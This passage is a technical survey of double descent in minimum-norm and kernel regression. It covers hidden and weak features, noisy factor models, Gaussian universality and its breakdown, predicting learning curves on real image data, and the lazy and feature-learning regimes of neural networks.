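Each new feature φ adds the rank-one matrix φφᵀ to X_OX_Oᵀ. While p < n, a typical new column is linearly independent of the others, so it raises the rank, and the new smallest non-zero eigenvalue is no larger than the old one. Once the rank is n, adding φφᵀ cannot lower any eigenvalue. Since ‖X_O⁺‖ is the inverse square root of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, it cannot decrease until p = n and cannot increase afterwards. Transtrum and colleagues prove this for each step, and show that columns that depend on earlier ones can move the peak or produce several peaks.

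A large bound does not always mean a large error. If n waves are fitted at n equally spaced points, X_OX_Oᵀ is a multiple of the identity and has no small eigenvalues, so each hidden wave adds its own coefficient to that of its alias without amplification. Transtrum and colleagues use this to explain why the discrete Fourier transform, a regression with exactly as many coefficients as data points, works well in practice. Dar and colleagues likewise stress that interpolation produces the peak only when the matrix to be inverted is ill-conditioned.

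*On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (Holzmüller, 2020) proves a lower bound on excess risk for nearly any feature distribution. If the label has variance at least σ² given the observed features, the expected excess risk for p ≥ n is at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n). Independent hidden features count towards this σ². In the example with D = 100 and n = 40, the bound at p = 40 is 24 times the null risk for any features that leave the same 0.6 of label variance unexplained. The bound is uninformative in the Fourier model, because the observed waves generally identify the input point and therefore determine the clean label. The peak still occurs there, so this condition on the label variance is sufficient for a peak but not necessary.

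Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, found the peak in sea surface temperature data. Using 1,727 weekly maps, each with 44,219 grid cells, they reconstructed whole maps from a few sensor locations as combinations of the 100 strongest spatial patterns, or modes. The sensors correspond to training examples and the modes to features. With no measurement noise, the error spiked as the number of sensors approached 100, or earlier when the sensor sites were random. When they first removed the remaining, weaker modes from the maps, the spike disappeared and 100 or more sensors gave an exact reconstruction. Near 100 sensors, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix to be inverted was about 10⁻⁷ for carefully placed sensors and 10⁻¹⁰ for random ones, so random placement amplified the weaker modes' contribution to the error far more.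 A ridge-type estimator removed the spike in every case.

### Features that are present but weak

A peak can also occur in a model that contains every feature, though not at p = n. Suppose the model contains all 1,100 features, 100 strong ones with variance 1 and 1,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001. The labels are noise-free, and the weak features carry 10% of the signal variance. The risk formula U × A (unlearned signal times amplification factor) predicts a risk of 65% of the null risk at n = 50, 164% at n = 100 and 18% at n = 200. The risk peaks where the number of samples matches the number of strong features. The amplification factor is about 16 there, and it multiplies the weak features' signal, nearly all of which the fit misses.

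When the whole signal lies in the strong directions, the same formula gives 50% at n = 50 and 1.6% at n = 100, and the peak disappears. So very weak features behave almost like hidden ones, and whether the peak appears depends on the signal they carry.

### Many noisy copies of a few factors

In the random-subset model the risk of the full model is still 1 − n/D of the null risk, because the signal has no preferred direction. Extra features help much more in a special case of the factor regression model, which Hastie and colleagues analyse. The hidden factors z₁, …, z_d are independent standard Gaussians and determine the label exactly, y = θᵀz. Each of the p features is a different mixture of the factors plus its own noise of variance 1:

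x_j = w_jᵀz + u_j, with ‖w_j‖ = 1.

They write ψ = d/p and r² = ‖θ‖², and assume that the mixtures cover the factors evenly. The features then have variance 1 + 1/ψ in d strong directions and variance 1 in the others, and the coefficients of the best linear predictor lie entirely in the span of the strong directions.

Even this best predictor cannot recover the factors exactly from noisy copies. Its residual has variance

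σ² = ψr²/(1 + ψ),

and since all variables are Gaussian, the residual is independent of the features and acts exactly as label noise. Unlike ordinary noise, it fades as features are added, because averaging over many copies cancels their individual errors. Corollary 4 of the paper gives the limiting risk. Its printed range for ψ, from 1 to infinity, is a slip. The model needs at least as many features as factors, so ψ lies between 0 and 1.

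The table gives predictions for d = 20, r = 1 and n = 400. As in the corollary, the excess risk is measured relative to the best linear predictor from the p features, so the error on the clean label is larger by the residual.

| Features p | Residual σ² | Excess risk | Error on the clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.056 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
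| 360 | 0.053 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 440 | 0.043 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0031 | 0.0081 |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.0036 |

This double-descent curve includes the first descent, and every label is an exact function of the factors. Hastie and colleagues simulated the clean-label model with d = 20 and r = 1 at several sample sizes, averaging 100 runs per point, and the results followed the predictions. For p > n, the risk fell steadily as p grew, reaching its lowest value in the limit of infinitely many features.

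The excess risk in that limit is about 0.0026. The noise in the features acts as a ridge penalty, as any long, flat tail does, and the fit approaches ridge regression on the true factors with λ = d/n, here 0.05. The excess risk comes from the shrinkage this penalty causes and is roughly (d/n)², so it falls as the number of examples grows. Bunea and colleagues allow more general mixtures and find that the minimum-norm interpolator can match ridge regression and principal-component regression without any tuning, and can beat predictors based on the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute coefficients.

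## Do the formulas hold for real features, kernels and neural networks?

The risk formula U × A assumes that each input is a linear transform of independent coordinates, x = Σ^{1/2}z, and that n and p are both large. Real features rarely meet the first assumption. Neighbouring pixels of an image depend on one another, and the features of a kernel are all functions of the same few input variables. The formula still predicts squared error well in most tests, because squared error usually depends on the features only through their covariance. This property, called universality, means that the risk is the same as if the features were Gaussian with that covariance.

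### Why the covariance is usually enough

Add the training inputs one at a time. Before a new input x arrives, the fit misses the part of β in the null space, Πβ. The new input removes one direction from that space:

Π_new = Π − Πx xᵀΠ/D, with D = xᵀΠx.

D is the squared distance from x to the span of the earlier inputs. If D is nearly the same for every x, we can replace it with its average, Tr(ΠΣ). Averaging over x then gives Π − ΠΣΠ/Tr(ΠΣ), which depends on the distribution of x only through Σ. The same step applies to each of the n examples.

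The argument fails if D varies a lot. One example is an input with a single non-zero entry, ±√p, in a random position, which resembles a one-hot encoding of p categories. The mean is zero and the covariance is the identity, as for isotropic Gaussian features. With clean labels, the minimum-norm fit recovers β_j exactly if some training input has its non-zero entry in position j, and sets it to zero otherwise. The expected error is therefore ‖β‖²(1 − 1/p)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/p) of the null risk. At p = 2n this is 61%, against 50% for Gaussian features, and at p = n it is 37%, against zero. The error is higher because D is p for an input whose position is new and 0 for one that repeats an earlier position, so repeats add no information.

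Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition that excludes such cases without requiring independent coordinates. It requires that, once the inputs are rescaled to unit covariance, every convex function of them that changes no faster than its argument stays close to its average. The distance √D is such a function when the features are isotropic. They add that kernel and random-feature models violate these conditions but still behave as the simple model predicts.

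The formula also needs many feature directions to be accurate for non-Gaussian features. With one training example, two features of variances 1 and 0.01, and the signal along the first, it gives κ = 0.1 and an error of 5% of the null risk, which is exact for Gaussian features. If the features take the values ±1 and ±0.1, the covariance is the same but the error is 0.02% of the null risk.

### Features from a random one-layer network

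Hastie and colleagues prove universality for one kind of strongly dependent feature. They multiply a Gaussian input z with d coordinates by a random weight matrix W and apply a nonlinear function φ to each output, so that x = φ(Wz). The labels are linear in the resulting p features, which are all functions of the same d < p variables. For example, if φ(t) = at² + b, the first 2d features determine all the others.

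Their Theorem 8 requires φ to be "purely nonlinear". For a standard Gaussian G, φ(G) must have mean zero and variance one, and it must be uncorrelated with G. As n, p and d grow in proportion, with γ > 1, the bias tends to

r²(1 − 1/γ),

and the variance to σ²/(γ − 1). These are the limits for independent isotropic features. The bias result averages over a random β with no preferred direction, so it does not cover each individual signal.

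The conditions on φ make the feature covariance nearly isotropic. The covariance of features i and j is a power series in w_i·w_j, the inner product of their weight vectors, and this inner product is of order 1/√d. The conditions remove the constant and linear terms, so the covariance is of order 1/d. The covariance alone does not determine the risk, and most of the proof deals with the dependence between features.

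Hastie and colleagues checked the theorem at n = 200 with a shifted and scaled absolute value as φ. The simulated variance followed the predicted curve for input dimensions d from 100 to 400, and depended on p/n but not on d/n. They also compared the total risk with the prediction at d = 100, but did not measure the noise-free term separately in either simulation.

### Predicting the error on real data

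Applying the formula to a real task requires the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficient along each eigenfunction. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) derived the formula with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and computed the eigenvalues and coefficients from the images and labels.

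Their noise-free test used a Gaussian kernel with a small ridge penalty on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The predicted learning curves closely matched averages over 160 training sets. The kernel's spectra on the two datasets were similar, but the digit labels had much more of their variance along the top eigenfunctions, and the error on digits fell faster. Similarly, within MNIST, telling 0 from 1 took fewer examples than telling 8 from 9, although the kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs. At small n, individual training sets scattered widely around the predicted average.

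*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) reads the budget equation as a conservation law: a kernel that learns some functions better must learn others worse.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, moved to much larger models. Their features are the derivatives of a network's output with respect to each of its weights, taken from image networks with 18 to 101 layers, both untrained and pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. They treated the labels of five image data sets as noiseless and predicted the error from the training data alone, with an estimator called generalised cross-validation. For an exact fit it becomes

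n · yᵀK⁻²y/(Tr K⁻¹)², where K = XXᵀ.

This works even though the training error is zero. For an exact fit, the error on example i after refitting without it is [K⁻¹y]_i/[K⁻¹]_ii, a shortcut Hastie and colleagues also give. Replacing each diagonal entry with the average diagonal entry and averaging the squared errors gives the estimator. For a signal with no preferred direction, the estimator's average is r²n/(p · Tr K⁻¹), which agrees with the earlier result r²κn/p because κ ≈ 1/Tr K⁻¹.

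The estimator tracked the true risk over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties. Bounds based on the length of the coefficient vector failed. With an untrained 18-layer network on images of clothing, ‖β̂‖/√n grew as the error fell. A minimum-norm fit to clean labels is never longer than β, so Wei and colleagues conclude from this growth that β is best thought of as infinitely long. Cui and colleagues' estimates for simpler kernels imply the same.

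These tests date from 2020 to 2022, and all of them measure the kernel matrix or its spectrum. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid using the kernel matrix. They start from the covariance of the pixels, with eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂, …, and approximate the kernel's eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian data, in the principal components of the images. Each product's eigenvalue is the matching product of the γ's times a constant that depends on the degree. For example, the product of the first two components has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂. They estimate the target's coefficients from a sample of labels.

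Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves on more than five million synthetic CIFAR-10-style images, over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and shrunken ImageNet photographs. The tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals and even digits from odd ones. The predictions closely matched the measured curves and also gave the number of examples needed to reduce the squared error on single polynomials to 0.5.

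The method needs a kernel that is wide compared with the data. Kernels that are not smooth where two inputs coincide, such as the Laplace kernel, also need pixels with a high effective dimension, measured by the effective rank R₀ of the pixel covariance. An R₀ of at least 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, and in some experiments the researchers evened out the pixel variances to raise R₀. The approximation gets worse as the data become simpler and less Gaussian, in the order CIFAR, house numbers, MNIST and a table of mushroom attributes.

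Canatar and colleagues predicted MNIST curves accurately from a measured spectrum, so the main source of error there is the approximate spectrum, not the risk formula. Karkada and colleagues likewise find that the formula usually contributes less error than other sources. They stress that the conditions under which it is exact "emphatically do not apply" to realistic kernel regression, but its error is small even at modest n.

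### Where the Gaussian picture fails

Universality of the squared error does not extend to the whole distribution of predictions. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, show this with noise-free labels and a model that contains all degree-2 polynomials of d Gaussian inputs. There are p = d(d+1)/2 such features, uncorrelated and of equal variance. Let the target be f = (G² − 1)/√2, where G is a single input coordinate. The fitted prediction on a new input then behaves like

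αf + τG₂,

where α is the retained share, G₂ is an independent Gaussian variable and τ is the size of the stray coefficients. The prediction inherits the skewed shape of f. If the target instead spreads over many quadratic terms, f is itself nearly Gaussian and so is the prediction.

At n = p/2 without a ridge penalty, α and τ are both 1/2, so the mean squared error is 1/4 + 1/4, or half the null risk, for either target. If the sign of the prediction is used to classify inputs by the sign of f, a Gaussian surrogate with the same means and covariances is wrong 25% of the time. For the single-coordinate target, the formula above gives an error rate of 29%.

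Wen and colleagues simulate random features with n and p of order d² and find that the Gaussian prediction is correct when training and testing both use squared error. For targets that depend on a few directions, it fails if either uses another loss. They correct this by adding a few non-Gaussian components, along the relevant directions, to an otherwise Gaussian model.

In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) find that the prediction xᵀβ̂ for a new input x behaves like xᵀμ plus independent Gaussian noise, where μ is the average fitted vector. The prediction is therefore Gaussian only if xᵀμ is. For a linear model with squared loss, the error depends only on the mean and covariance of x, even when the predictions are not Gaussian.

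The simulation used 50 samples of 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution. With squared loss, the Gaussian surrogate predicted the error correctly even though the model's predictions were visibly non-Gaussian. The surrogate's error prediction failed when the loss included some absolute error, and it also failed for MNIST digit classification. The theory relies on a conjectured comparison principle. It also requires a strictly positive ridge penalty, so it does not directly cover the minimum-norm interpolator.

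The choice of training loss doesn't matter for exact fits to clean labels, because any regression loss that is zero only at a perfect fit leads to the same minimum-norm interpolator as the ridge penalty shrinks to zero. Predictions about quantities other than the squared error on new inputs, such as the rate of wrong signs or of very large errors, can still be wrong.

### Networks whose features barely move

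The formulas carry over to neural networks through linearisation. Let f(z; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on input z, and let θ₀ be the weights before training. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

This is a linear regression on the derivatives ∇f(z; θ₀), the features that Wei and colleagues used. Its coefficients are the changes in the weights. Gradient descent with one step size converges to the smallest change that fits the labels, so the trained network is a minimum-norm interpolator. Researchers call this regime lazy training.

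Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a sufficient condition for an interpolating network close to the linear solution to exist. Let Φ be the matrix of training features at θ₀, and let L bound how fast this matrix changes per unit of movement in the weights. The condition is

L × (length of the minimum-norm weight change) ≤ (smallest singular value of Φ)/4.

The features must change little over the distance the weights have to move during training. Scaling up the output achieves this for some families of networks, because smaller weight changes are then enough.

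The network's initialisation and step sizes both affect the noise-free error. The regression fits the labels minus the network's initial output, so a random initial function becomes part of the signal to learn unless the initialisation makes it zero. If one layer has a larger step size than another, training minimises a weighted length in which changes to that layer count for less, so its features have more influence on the fit.

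Canatar and colleagues tested the correspondence on a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, 25 inputs and a linear target, at several noise levels. The trained network followed the kernel prediction up to a certain sample size. Beyond that size, finite-width effects dominated the error.

### Networks that learn their features

When the weights move far, the features change during training, and the spectrum and the alignment change with them. A model with two uncorrelated features of variance 1 shows how much this can matter. Write each coefficient as b_j = u_j² − v_j² and start every u_j and v_j at the same value s, so that the model initially predicts zero. There is one training example, (1, 0.5), with label 2. Gradient flow leads to

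b_j = 2s² sinh(c x_j),

where x_j is the training value of feature j and c takes the value that makes the fit exact.

With a large start, s = 10, the weights hardly move, and the result is the minimum-norm fit (1.6, 0.8). With a small start, s = 0.01, the result is about (1.993, 0.014). If the true coefficients are (2, 0), the error is 20% of the null risk after the large start and about 0.006% after the small one. In the linearised model, feature j has a weight proportional to u_j² + v_j². These feature weights start equal, but training from the small start makes the first about 141 times the second, in effect rescaling the features towards the one that best explains the label.

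This rescaling is a guess that can be wrong. If the true coefficients were (0, 4), the label would be the same, but the large start would leave 80% of the null risk and the small start 124%, which is worse than predicting zero.

Learned features seem to help on natural images. Wei and colleagues found that derivative features from pretrained networks predicted better than those from untrained ones because they were better aligned with the labels, even though their eigenvalues decayed less favourably. A formula based on the spectrum alone would not account for this gain. Wei and colleagues also compared three ways of reusing a pretrained network on a new task. The table gives the share of test images that each method misclassified.

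| Task and network | Training all weights further | Regression on frozen derivative features | Regression on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101, 101 layers | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

Frozen derivative features came within 1.4 to 6 percentage points of full training, so linear theory describes much of this second stage of learning, but it does not explain how pretraining produced such good features. The risk formula also cannot be applied directly to a network's final features on the same training set, because its derivation treats the training inputs as independent draws, and features fitted to that set's labels are not independent.

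The gap should be widest for targets that depend on a few directions of a high-dimensional input. Kernels like those of Ghorbani and colleagues need close to d³ examples to learn a cubic function of a single coordinate, because their eigenvalues don't depend on direction. A network that turns its weights towards that coordinate gives it a larger eigenvalue, much as weighting the relevant features did in the sparse example. In their last lecture, Misiakiewicz and Montanari discuss how lazy training fails on functions of one direction.

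Kernel eigenvalues can still predict the order in which networks learn functions in the feature-learning regime. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in this regime on single polynomials of Gaussian data and of images. The networks learned polynomials with larger eigenvalues faster, but the training time grew like one over the square root of the eigenvalue, rather than one over the eigenvalue as in a linearised network. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore took about ten times as long to learn, instead of a hundred times as long.
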